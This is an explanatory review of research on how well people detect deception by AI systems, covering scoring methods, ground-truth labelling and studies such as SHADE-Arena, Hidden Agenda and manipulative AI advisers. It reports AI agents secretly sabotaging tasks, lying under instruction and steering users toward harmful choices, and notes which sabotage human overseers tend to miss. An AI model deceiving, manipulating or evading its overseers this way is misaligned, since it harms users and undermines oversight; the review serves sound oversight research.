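# Incentives, expertise and stakes of human judges in studies of AI deception

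## What does it mean to judge whether an AI is deceiving, and how is accuracy scored?

Deception detection means judging whether someone is trying to create a false belief. Psychologists have measured how well people do this since at least the 1940s, mostly by asking students to judge strangers who lie or tell the truth. Researchers now study how well people detect deception by AI systems, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These systems write text and also act for their users by running code, sending e-mail and booking travel. Some people's jobs therefore include checking what an AI system does. These overseers may have to notice when the system is misleading them.

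Most of the evidence on whether people can notice deception by an AI comes from experiments on students, volunteers and online workers. They earn little, lose nothing if they make a mistake, and in many cases have no training for the task. An overseer's position can differ on all of these points, so the accuracy figures from these experiments may not apply to oversight.

### The parts of a study

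In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues recruited 424 crowd workers as judges through Prolific, an online platform that pays people for short tasks. The judges earned a flat £15 an hour. Some of their questions tested reading or factual knowledge. For the deception questions, a judge read the transcript of an AI assistant at work, answered "Is the AI assistant's behavior suspicious?" with yes or no, and rated their confidence. The assistant was the sender, the party whose honesty is in question. The researchers counted 202 of the 306 transcripts, or items, as deceptive. They scored every answer against the ground truth, the independent record of which items really are deceptive.

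Studies of human liars use much the same design. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgements*, report that in the typical experiment, 41 judges each assess 52-second messages from 16 senders, one per sender. In most of these experiments, exactly half the messages were lies.

Other designs let the judge ask questions. Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *RogueAI*, set up a game at an Italian science festival in which a visitor could ask each of two chatbots up to four questions. The visitor knew that one chatbot had permission to deceive, and had to choose which one to shut off.

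### Deception, error and manipulation

Deception is behaviour that fosters a belief the sender has reason to treat as false. It depends on the sender's information, so whether a statement is true does not settle whether it is deceptive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives several examples. A politician who says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is not lying even if there are no weapons. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his captors by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner has lied, even though the comrade happens to be there. In another example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She answers, correctly, that her ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she went on a date with her ex last night. A judge who only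 checked facts would wrongly classify Mary as honest and the politician as deceptive.

Language models often make honest errors. A chatbot may invent a court case because its training left it with a bad guess, but the same sentence would be deception if the system had the right answer available and steered the user away from it. It is much less clear whether an AI system can *intend* anything. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) avoids this question by requiring only that a system systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a stricter definition. It focuses on systems that act because of the effect they expect on another mind, as a poker player does when bluffing, and contrasts them with a stick insect, whose body fools predators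 without a plan. "Reason to treat as false" falls between these positions because it requires evidence that the system had the right answer available, but not proof of a plan.

Manipulation means steering someone's choice by bypassing or exploiting their judgment, with or without false statements. It is often secret, but it doesn't have to be. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that a guilt trip can work openly. Some definitions are narrower and require secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user.

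Studies often don't separate these categories. Xu and colleagues took transcripts from three sources, including Hidden Agenda, a Google DeepMind experiment in which a friendly AI tutor tried to get its user to click a suspicious link, look up someone's e-mail address or run disguised code. The tutor could do this without saying anything false. The question about "suspicious" behaviour usefully covers this case, but it also covers incompetence, so a judge who sensibly flags an odd blunder is marked wrong.

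### How researchers fix the ground truth for an AI

Researchers can usually tell human senders when to lie, or ask them afterwards whether they did, but they can't rely on an AI system's answer about whether it was deceiving. They have three substitutes, each of which produces a somewhat different kind of item.

The simplest method is to tell the system to deceive. In Web of Lies, another Google DeepMind experiment, some assistants were instructed to defend wrong answers to factual questions. But knowing that an assistant was given such an instruction doesn't establish which of its statements are deceptive. The deceptive chatbot in RogueAI was allowed but not required to lie, so any given reply might be true. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by keeping, as deceptive items, only the Web of Lies conversations in which the user gave up a correct answer or lost more than 20 percent of their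 confidence in it. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also selects deceptions that had already fooled someone, which are probably harder than average to catch.

Smith and colleagues raise the more fundamental concern that a model under such instructions may be playing a part. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt that cast it as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. The model lied, but its response reads like fiction, with descriptions of its ramrod posture and unwavering gaze. A judge who learns to spot this kind of performance may not have learned to spot a system that intends to mislead its user.

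A second method gives the system a hidden goal and lets it decide how to pursue it. Hidden Agenda and SHADE-Arena both do this. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent carries out an ordinary task, such as organising e-mail, while secretly pursuing a harmful one, such as leaking information. Xu and colleagues counted a SHADE-Arena transcript as deceptive if the agent completed both tasks, and as honest if it completed only the ordinary one. The honest transcripts could therefore include failed attempts at sabotage, and a judge who noticed one would be scored as raising a false alarm. For Hidden Agenda, the researchers created honest transcripts by cutting each original conversation off before any deception began and having another model, GPT-4o-mini, write the rest, so honest and deceptive transcripts could differ in style as well as in honesty.

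The remaining method is to show that the system knew its statement was false. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, start with a prompt that gives a model a motive to misstate a fact. They then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They count a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief, and an inaccuracy when the belief itself is wrong. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies this idea to customer service. The agent first answers a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund to their original card. Only agents that answer correctly go on to the scored conversation, where they have a private business reason to refuse. In a parallel condition the agent is explicitly ordered to lie, which substantially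 raised the rate of deception for most of the eighteen models tested. Items from "told to deceive" studies may therefore poorly represent what systems do under pressure alone.

Neither of these benchmarks used human judges, but a study of human judges could borrow their labels, which contain some error. Ren and colleagues use a language model to extract what each answer asserts, and the resulting verdicts agreed with hand labelling 86.4% of the time. Scored against labels like these, a judge who was always right would appear to be wrong on about one item in seven. The pressure prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and found it very hard to persuade otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had changed its belief about itself. If so, it would be a mistake to label its answers as lies.

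### Honesty and authorship are different questions

Many more experiments ask people whether a human or an AI wrote a text. This differs from judging deception, because AI-written text can be entirely honest and a human can use a chatbot to polish a lie. In RogueAI, the visitor already knows that both parties are machines, and so does an overseer.

*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports how accurately people identified the origin of news-like items and judged whether the content of the same items was genuine. For AI-written texts with legitimate content, people identified the origin correctly 44.6% of the time, which is below chance, but were right about whether the content was genuine 65.8% of the time. For AI-written fakes, the figures were 58.6% and 75.1%. So people who cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text may still have a fair idea whether to believe it. However, in judging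 whether content is genuine, people assess whether it is false without assessing what the sender knew.

The term "hit" also means different things in authorship and deception studies. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a hit is an AI that the judge recognises as an AI, whereas in a deception study it is a deceptive item that the judge calls deceptive. Authorship experiments provide useful indirect evidence because they show how closely people read machine-written text and which people read it best, but their percentages do not measure how well people detect deception.

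### Scoring the judges

Averaging across decades of research on human liars, Bond and DePaulo found that judges correctly classify about 47% of lies and 61% of truths. The hit rate, H, is the share of deceptive items that judges call deceptive, which is 0.47 for these judges. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of honest items that judges call deceptive, which is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. The base rate is the share of all items that are deceptive. With a base rate of one half, these judges are right (47 + 61) / 2 = 54% of the time.

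That 54% mixes up two things, the judges' skill and their general readiness to cry foul. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used in research on perception, separates them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, name lie detection as one of its applications. The theory supposes that every item gives the judge some impression of dishonesty. Deceptive items give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The judge picks a threshold and calls everything above it deceptive. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the distance of the threshold from the neutral point midway between them:

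d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In the example, z(0.47) = −0.075 and z(0.39) = −0.279, which gives a d′ of about 0.20 and a c of about 0.18. A judge with a d′ of zero cannot tell the groups apart. A judge with a d′ of 2 could catch 93% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 31%, so 0.20 is very low. The positive c means that these judges lean towards answering "honest", which is known as truth bias.

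The table below keeps sensitivity fixed at the value from the example and moves only the threshold.

| Judges | H | F | d′ | c | Correct, half of items deceptive | Correct, two-thirds deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 47% | 39% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 54% | 52% |
| No leaning | 54% | 46% | 0.20 | 0 | 54% | 54% |
| Suspicious | 73% | 65% | 0.20 | −0.50 | 54% | 60% |

The suspicious judges catch far more lies than the others but are no better at telling lies from truths. When half the items are deceptive, all three groups have the same accuracy. When two-thirds are deceptive, roughly the proportion that Xu and colleagues used, suspicion alone raises accuracy by eight percentage points, and a judge who called every item deceptive would score about 67%. Suspicion lowers accuracy when deception is rare.

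Automated detectors face the same trade-off. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of falsification. It caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when set to raise a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when set to 1%, so a hit rate means very little without its false-alarm rate.

Scores from different formats can be compared only after conversion. Visitors to the RogueAI game picked the deceptive chatbot 56.6% of the time. Choosing between two candidates is easier than judging one alone, because the judge can compare them. Under the usual assumptions, 56.6% correct in a two-way choice corresponds to a d′ of about 0.24. Bond and DePaulo report the same mean d′ for human liars, but for single verdicts it corresponds to less than 55% correct. Their paper also gives a "d" of roughly 0.40, which is easy to mistake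 for d′ but compares the judges' accuracy with how much judges differ from one another.

d′ is independent of bias only if the impressions in both groups follow normal curves with equal spread. Researchers can test this with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no answers, which is one reason to collect graded ratings.

### Incentives, stakes and expertise

An incentive is a reward or penalty that depends on how the judge performs, such as a bonus for each correct verdict. The £15 an hour that Xu and colleagues paid is not an incentive in this sense, because it did not depend on accuracy.

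The judge's stakes are what the judge, or others who depend on the judge, lose if the verdict is wrong. An overseer who approves sabotaged software may lose a job, and its users may lose much more. Stakes and incentives do not always match. A crowd worker can earn a bonus for accuracy on items that affect nobody, and an overseer on a fixed salary can face grave consequences with no bonus.

The sender's stakes are what the sender gains by being believed and loses by being caught. A study described as high-stakes may have high stakes only for the sender. The instructions in RogueAI told both chatbots that the one found guilty would be permanently shut off, while the festival visitors who judged them stood to lose nothing. Research on human liars has the same imbalance. In Bond and DePaulo's collection, more than 40% of the groups of senders had some special motivation to succeed, compared with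 barely 12% of the groups of judges.

Money or consequences might make a judge look harder, which could raise d′, or might only move the judge's threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of juries, which want more evidence before they convict if the sentence is severe. This change in response bias protects some innocent defendants and frees some guilty ones, even if the jury is no better at telling them apart.

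Judges can also have different kinds of expertise. Some, such as police officers, have jobs that supposedly make them good at catching liars. Others know the subject matter, and can see that a claim is wrong or an action makes no sense. A third group knows how AI systems fail, what they tend to say, and which oddities are harmless. Xu and colleagues recruited crowd workers from a pool with experience in testing and evaluating AI models, so these workers had some expertise of the third kind. But they could not tell from that experience alone whether a particular line of code in a transcript was sabotage. A programmer might spot such sabotage at once when an experienced detective would miss it.

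## How well have people detected AI deception in studies so far, and who were the judges?

Researchers have tested people against deceptive AI systems in two main ways. Some show judges a finished transcript, ask whether the AI behaved suspiciously, and score the answers against the ground truth. Others let people talk to a deceptive system and measure how much it changes their answers or preferences. Researchers usually don't ask these targets of the deception whether the AI behaved suspiciously, so the results show only indirectly whether they noticed anything.

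The results depend heavily on the kind of deception. Crowd workers reading transcripts were usually right about a chatbot tutor with a hidden agenda, but were wrong more often than right about agents that may have secretly carried out sabotage during office work. People who received advice from deceptive systems often followed it, and in one experiment most of them called it helpful. None of the main experiments compared judges with different pay or stakes.

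### Crowd workers reading transcripts

Xu and colleagues recruited their judges from a group of workers that Prolific labels "Fact Checkers". After the researchers excluded four people who failed attention checks, 420 remained. They answered 18 questions on average in 53 minutes, or about one every three minutes. They earned a flat £15 an hour, roughly 74p a question. Each judge had an hour in total, and a red border appeared around the answer box after ten minutes on one question. Judges could search the web and use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so some of their verdicts may reflect an AI's help.

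The judges covered nine sets of questions, and only 306 of the 1,886 items were deception transcripts. If the researchers spread the items evenly, a typical judge saw about three of these transcripts, mixed in with science and reading questions, and had almost no chance to learn what normal behaviour looks like.

Two of the three transcript sets, Hidden Agenda and Web of Lies, come from experiments in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024). In those experiments, people talked to the assistants directly. The crowd workers only read the conversations afterwards, but they had an advantage over the original users because they were asked to look for something suspicious.

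Xu and colleagues took the majority of up to three verdicts per transcript. They reported accuracy on a test portion containing about 60% of the transcripts in each set, and used the rest to tune other parts of the study. The table gives their results, with confidence intervals calculated from the number of test transcripts. The last column shows the accuracy a judge would get by answering "suspicious" every time, based on the share of deceptive transcripts in each full set.

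| Transcript set | Test transcripts | Single judges correct | Majority correct | 95% interval for majority | Always "suspicious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 60 | 77.8% | 83.3% | 72–91% | 64% |
| Web of Lies | 60 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 61–83% | 67% |
| SHADE-Arena | 64 | 43.8% | 42.2% | 31–54% | 67% |
| All three | 184 | 64.5% | 65.8% | 59–72% | 66% |

Across all the sets combined, the majority verdicts were no more accurate than answering "suspicious" for every transcript. This comparison is approximate because the share of deceptive transcripts in each test portion could differ by several percentage points from the share in the full set. The results also varied widely between sets.

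Hidden Agenda was the only set on which the judges clearly did better than they would have by always giving the same answer. If they were equally accurate on deceptive and honest transcripts, their 83.3% accuracy would correspond to a d′ of about 1.9, far above the roughly 0.20 typical for judges of human liars. But GPT-4o-mini wrote most of each honest transcript in this set, including the user's messages. A judge could have scored well by noticing that the honest conversations sounded artificial or that little happened in them. Without honest transcripts from real users, it's hard to tell how much of the 83.3% reflects an ability to spot manipulation.

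On Web of Lies, the judges scored about six points higher than they would have by giving the same answer every time, a difference that could be due to chance with 60 transcripts. The judges could look up the facts that the deceptive assistants got wrong, so the result partly measures fact-checking. Fact-checking helps against a deceiver who states falsehoods, but not against one who misleads with true statements.

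The SHADE-Arena result is the most worrying for oversight because reading these transcripts most resembles an overseer's work. The judges may have scored below 50% because they leaned towards answering "not suspicious", rather than because the agents actively fooled them. Judges who could not tell the two kinds of transcript apart and flagged 27% of each would be right about 27% of the deceptive transcripts and 73% of the honest ones. With two-thirds of the transcripts deceptive, their overall accuracy would be 42%.

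The judges may also sometimes have been marked wrong for noticing failed attempts at sabotage, which the labels count as honest. It is unclear how many of the 35 honest transcripts contain such an attempt, but mislabelling cannot explain the whole result. About 43 of the 64 test transcripts should have been successful sabotage, and the majority verdict was right on only 27 transcripts. Even if every correct verdict was for a successful sabotage, the judges missed about 16 of the 43, more than a third.

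Majority voting did not help on this set, which suggests that the judges tended to miss the same things. According to Xu and colleagues, they caught behaviour that resembled familiar fraud, such as manipulating social media, but missed sabotage detectable only by checking each action against the instructions, such as allocating the wrong payment amount. Similarly, judges in Hidden Agenda noticed when the tutor was trying to get a researcher's e-mail address but were more easily fooled by suspicious links presented as educational resources.

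### Advisers that are always wrong

Unlike judges of transcripts, who know they are looking for deception, people who use a chatbot for advice usually aren't looking for it and have to detect it during the conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on people in this position.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball or a scaled-down Earth of the same size is smoother, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an AI adviser (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth) and answered again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. Since the model could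 answer the questions correctly without these instructions, its arguments for wrong answers count as deception rather than honest error.

During the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. As feedback, some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

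The first three experiments used 123, 128 and 420 psychology undergraduates, after exclusions, from one American university. Students who tried out the questions in a preliminary study received course credit. For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 386 crowd workers through Prolific at $16.50 an hour. Of these, 263 made the decisions and others played the adviser so that the researchers could compare human and AI advice. No participant earned more for being right.

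The table shows how often participants switched to the AI adviser's answer in the final conversation.

| Experiment | Final question | Feedback | Adviser had been always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | The participant's most confident correct answer | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
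| 3 | The participant's most confident correct answer | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | One the participant was confident about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Experiment 3 gives the clearest evidence on feedback because the researchers assigned it at random. On the final question, which participants had answered correctly with 95% confidence on average, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, people followed the adviser 67% of the time if it had always been right before, and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on how much people relied on the adviser unless they were told the answers were wrong.

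Feedback seems to have taught people which source to distrust, rather than how to recognise a deceptive argument. It had a similar effect in another part of Experiment 3, where the adviser gave a one-line hint naming an answer, with no argument. People followed 25% of hints from a source that had always been right and 6% from one that had always been wrong. An overseer who learned this way would be poorly prepared for a system that is honest for months before deceiving anyone.

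Jones and colleagues also tested whether people could tell good arguments from bad ones without relying on the adviser's record. In the first conversations, before there was any record, people accepted the AI's argument 82% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false. Counting the rejection of a false argument as a hit and the rejection of a true one as a false alarm gives a hit rate of 40%, a false-alarm rate of 18% and a d′ of about 0.66. In the final conversations of Experiments 1, 2 and 4, people accepted 81% of true arguments and 78% of false ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.11.

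Rejecting an argument isn't the same as calling it deceptive, so these values can't be compared directly with those for human liars. A plausible explanation for the drop is that the first conversations were about questions on which participants felt confident, while many of the final ones were about questions on which they were unsure. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimated that true arguments had almost no advantage over false ones when people started out 50% confident, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points when they started out 90% confident. People noticed that something was wrong mainly when they already had a firm view of the answer, which is also when they are least likely to want advice.

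Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate original answers but were no harder to persuade. This is weak evidence about real specialists, since only 3% of the self-ratings were "Advanced". Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking tended to be somewhat more resistant.

Even participants who knew that the adviser was unreliable could not tell whether it was making errors or had been instructed to mislead them. In Experiment 1, they rated the likelihood of each explanation on a seven-point scale. For the adviser that was always wrong, the averages were 5.7 for errors and 5.9 for instructions to mislead. In Experiment 3, people who had conversations without feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as more deceptive than the always-right one, but followed both equally often. Measuring only reliance can therefore miss suspicion that people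 don't act on.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may not have been very motivated and people might do better if more were at stake. Some other persuasion experiments, including one by Liu and colleagues (2026), paid people for correct answers. The instruction to argue for a wrong answer may also seem artificial, although Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human approval can itself make a model better at convincing people of wrong answers.

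### Advisers with a hidden objective

Manipulation can be harder to notice in a choice between options than in a factual question, because the choice has no correct answer that a careful person could work out. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people advice on hypothetical choices of this kind. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others chose how to respond to low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

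Each choice had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. The worse purchases included a product that probably did not exist and a subscription whose cost would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten turns with an AI adviser based on GPT-4o, and rated them again. One version of the adviser was neutral. A second had a hidden objective, which the researchers expressed as a score of 100 points for steering the participant to a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones and none for the best. A third had the same objective and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. All three had access to the participant's personality traits.

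In the purchasing scenarios, participants moved towards a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the second adviser and 59.6% with the third, compared with 28.3% with the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. (The paper's abstract gives different numbers for purchases, including 35.8% for the neutral adviser, but the effect sizes in the paper match the figures used here.) The neutral adviser's figures show that some people drift towards a worse option without any manipulation. Hidden objectives increased that drift by roughly 30 percentage points, and adding the list of tactics did not increase it further.

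*PNAS* published the study in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. A Nonalgorithmic blog post about the published version, *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), reports shifts of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional choices. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend somewhat on the analysis, though the direction does not.

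Sabour and colleagues asked participants to rate the adviser's helpfulness and to leave comments, but did not ask whether it was deceiving them. In each group with a manipulative adviser, between 76% and 87% of people found it helpful. In comments on the purchasing scenarios, 13.2% of people with the second adviser and 28.9% of those with the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with nobody who had the neutral adviser. For the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8.1%, 9.7% and 2.5%, and the differences could be due to chance.

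These comments are the study's closest equivalent to hit rates and false-alarm rates. They suggest that people rarely become suspicious without a prompt, but also rarely suspect an honest adviser. The true hit rate is probably higher, since some people may not have written down their doubts. Each group had only about 40 members, so 13.2% is around five people. Even so, the adviser with the list of tactics aroused more suspicion over purchases than the one without it, though the two were about equally effective. Established sales tricks may be easier to recognise than advice aimed at the wrong goal.

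*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests an interface that points out manipulation people might miss. The 488 participants were American crowd workers who earned $14 an hour for a half-hour study, and most used AI at least weekly. Each chose a topic and exchanged seven to ten messages with an agent that was secretly trying to strengthen a harmful belief about it. For example, the agent might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. For 238 participants, the interface gave a warning after the agent's third reply. It then labelled manipulative messages, and participants who clicked on them saw the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

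Participants who saw no warnings moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief that the agent was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those who were warned. Warned participants also rated the agent's good intentions lower, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. The groups differed less in whether they planned to act on the advice. Even with labels on the screen, participants challenged the agent's motives in only 4.6% of their messages and showed no resistance in 40.5%.

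The result shows that people can use accurate information about manipulation, but not that they, or an automated system, can obtain it from the conversation. The labels came from the agent, which had to plan its tactic before writing each reply. The researchers had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently annotated 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with kappa scores between 0.35 and 0.49 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's labels agreed with theirs hardly better than chance. If researchers who study manipulation have trouble agreeing on which tactics a reply contains, it would be unfair to blame only low pay or lack of interest when crowd workers miss them.

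The experiment also had no honest agent, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate. The warnings may have helped people tell good advice from bad, or they may have made people distrust everything the agent wrote. Either change would reduce the movement towards a harmful belief. A warning that made people distrust all advice would do damage in ordinary use, where most advice is honest.

### Pay, expertise and stakes in these experiments

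None of these experiments can show how incentives affect accuracy, because none varied the judges' incentives. Xu and colleagues paid everyone the same hourly rate, and so did the researchers who tested the warning interface. Jones and colleagues used students in three experiments and better-documented paid workers in the fourth, but they also changed the AI model and the selection of questions, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of pay.

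Xu and colleagues selected workers with experience of testing AI but had no comparison group without it, and they note that experts might perform very differently. Jones and colleagues measured self-rated expertise but didn't select for it. In all four studies, judges had nothing to lose by being wrong, and nobody else depended on their answers. The researchers instead varied the sender's behaviour and the information people received about it. Feedback and warnings both made a large difference, so poor performance in these studies may not reflect a fixed limit on people's ability to detect deception.

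| Study | Judges | Pay and consequences | Expertise | Time | Ground truth | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 420 crowd workers, across all question sets | Flat £15 an hour | Some experience of testing AI | About 3 minutes per question | Whether the hidden task succeeded or the user was misled | Majority right on 83.3%, 73.3% and 42.2% of three transcript sets |
| Jones and colleagues, Experiments 1–3 | 671 undergraduates | No reward for accuracy | Self-rated, few advanced | Up to 5 minutes per conversation | Questions with known answers | In Experiment 3, 21% followed an always-wrong adviser with feedback and 48% without |
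| Jones and colleagues, Experiment 4 | 263 crowd workers taking advice | $16.50 an hour, no reward for accuracy | Self-rated, few advanced | Up to 5 minutes per conversation | Questions with known answers | With feedback, 90% followed an AI that had been always right and 55% one that had been half right |
| Sabour and colleagues | 233 people taking advice | Hypothetical choices | None required | At least 10 turns per choice | Best option as designed by the researchers | Harmful shifts in 42–61% of cases with a hidden objective and 13–28% without |
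| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | 488 crowd workers taking advice | Flat $14 an hour | Mostly frequent AI users | 7–10 messages in a half-hour study | Agent's instructions and its own plan | Beliefs moved 15.3 points without warnings and 3.3 with them |

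## What limits human lie detection, and do professional lie-catchers escape the limit?

Experiments on deceptive AI systems are few and recent, but psychologists have spent decades testing how well people detect human lies and can largely explain why people do so poorly. The main reason is that a stranger's words and behaviour contain little evidence of lying, and only part of the failure comes from misjudging that evidence. If the same were true of AI systems, paying judges more or hiring professionals would do little to improve detection.

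### Accuracy barely varies

Bond and DePaulo collected 206 documents dated between 1941 and 2005, covering 24,483 judges and 4,435 senders. They left out judges who had special training, knew the sender or used an aid such as a polygraph, so their average of 54% correct applies to people judging a stranger on the spot and without help. Most of the judges were students, and few had any incentive to be accurate.

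Average accuracy varies little between studies. Of the 292 groups of judges who gave lie-or-truth verdicts, more than three-quarters averaged above 50%, but fewer than one in seven averaged above 60%. The best group scored 73% and the worst 31%, but small groups often produce extreme averages by chance. When Bond and DePaulo allowed for this, the standard deviation between studies was only about 4.5 percentage points, so the true average in most studies probably lay between 45% and 63%.

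Individual judges also differ less than their scores suggest. Someone with a true accuracy of 54% who judges 16 messages, the typical number, has about a one in fourteen chance of getting at least 12 right, which could look like talent. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) summarises Bond and DePaulo's second analysis, from 2008, as showing that people barely differ in their ability to detect deceit. Senders vary more, as some seem honest even when they lie and others seem dishonest even when they tell the truth.

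### Poor judges or poor evidence?

Judges' accuracy may be low because they look for the wrong signs, such as averted eyes, or because there are few useful signs to find. Hartwig and Bond compared these explanations using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to describe how people judge something they can't observe directly. Just as a doctor uses symptoms to judge whether a patient has cancer, a judge of deception relies on cues such as how detailed a story is or how nervous the sender seems.

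The model breaks accuracy down into three factors:

r_acc = R_Dec × R_Per × G

r_acc is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the judge is always right. R_Dec measures how well the best statistical combination of the cues predicts whether the sender is lying, so it describes the evidence rather than the judge. R_Per measures how well the cues predict the judge's verdicts, and it is low if the judge applies the cues inconsistently or reacts to something else. G is the correlation between these two sets of predictions, and it is high if the judge gives each cue about the right relative weight. The equation assumes that the part of the truth that the cues don't explain is unrelated to the part of the verdicts that they don't explain.

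Suppose a judge reads 50 lies and 50 truths, and the only cue is whether a story is vague. If 30 of the lies and 20 of the truths are vague, the judge does best by calling every vague story a lie. This judge uses the evidence perfectly but still misses 20 lies and accuses 20 honest people. The table compares this judge with a careless one, who follows the cue four times in five and otherwise does the opposite. It also shows what happens if the cue is much stronger.

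| Judge | Lies that are vague | Truths that are vague | R_Dec | R_Per | G | r_acc | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, weak cue | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 60% |
| Careless, weak cue | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Perfect, strong cue | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 95% |
| Careless, strong cue | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 77% |

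A perfectly consistent judge does only four percentage points better than a careless one with the weak cue, but 18 points better with the strong cue. A careless judge with the strong cue also does far better than a perfectly consistent judge with the weak one.

G is 1 throughout the table because there is only one cue and both judges use it in the right direction. Suppose that half the senders fidget, regardless of whether they are lying or vague, and a judge rates dishonesty by giving one point for vagueness and one for fidgeting. G falls to 0.71 because half the weight goes to a useless cue. With the weak version of the vagueness cue, r_acc falls from 0.20 to 0.14.

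For real judges, Hartwig and Bond estimated R_Dec at 0.36 from 59 groups of senders and R_Per at 0.63 from 30 groups. They took an overall accuracy of 0.21 from Bond and DePaulo's data and calculated that G must be about 0.93:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

A perfectly consistent judge who gave every cue the right weight would therefore reach a correlation of only 0.36 with the truth. That is about 65% correct if half the statements are lies and the evidence is normally distributed. Hartwig and Bond cite a review of other kinds of human judgement in which the cues predicted the truth at 0.80 and people's accuracy averaged 0.56.

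The high value of G was surprising because people's stated beliefs about lying are mostly wrong. In a survey of 58 countries, gaze aversion was the most commonly named sign of lying in 51. But Hartwig and Bond found that eye contact correlates only weakly with people's verdicts (−0.15). Judges are much more likely to suspect senders who seem incompetent or ambivalent. They also tend to believe detailed stories, and truthful stories do contain somewhat more detail. Across 57 cues, Hartwig and Bond found no case in which judges reliably read a valid cue backwards. The typical mistake was to treat a slightly useful cue as a very useful one.

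They concluded that weak evidence limits accuracy more than bad judgement does, and that the best way to improve lie detection is to make liars and truth-tellers behave more differently. This would explain why training usually helps so little. In one experiment they cite, training in either real or made-up cues improved accuracy slightly, so the benefit may have come from making the judges try harder.

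The three factors are a better guide to the relative size of the problems than to their exact values. Hartwig and Bond calculated G from averages across different studies instead of measuring it within each study. If the unexplained parts of the truth and the verdicts are slightly correlated, as they are in research on other judgements, G falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. The 0.21 is also on a scale that makes accuracy look higher, because it compares accuracy with how much judges differ from one another. Individual verdicts in Bond and DePaulo's collection correlate with the truth at only about 0.08.

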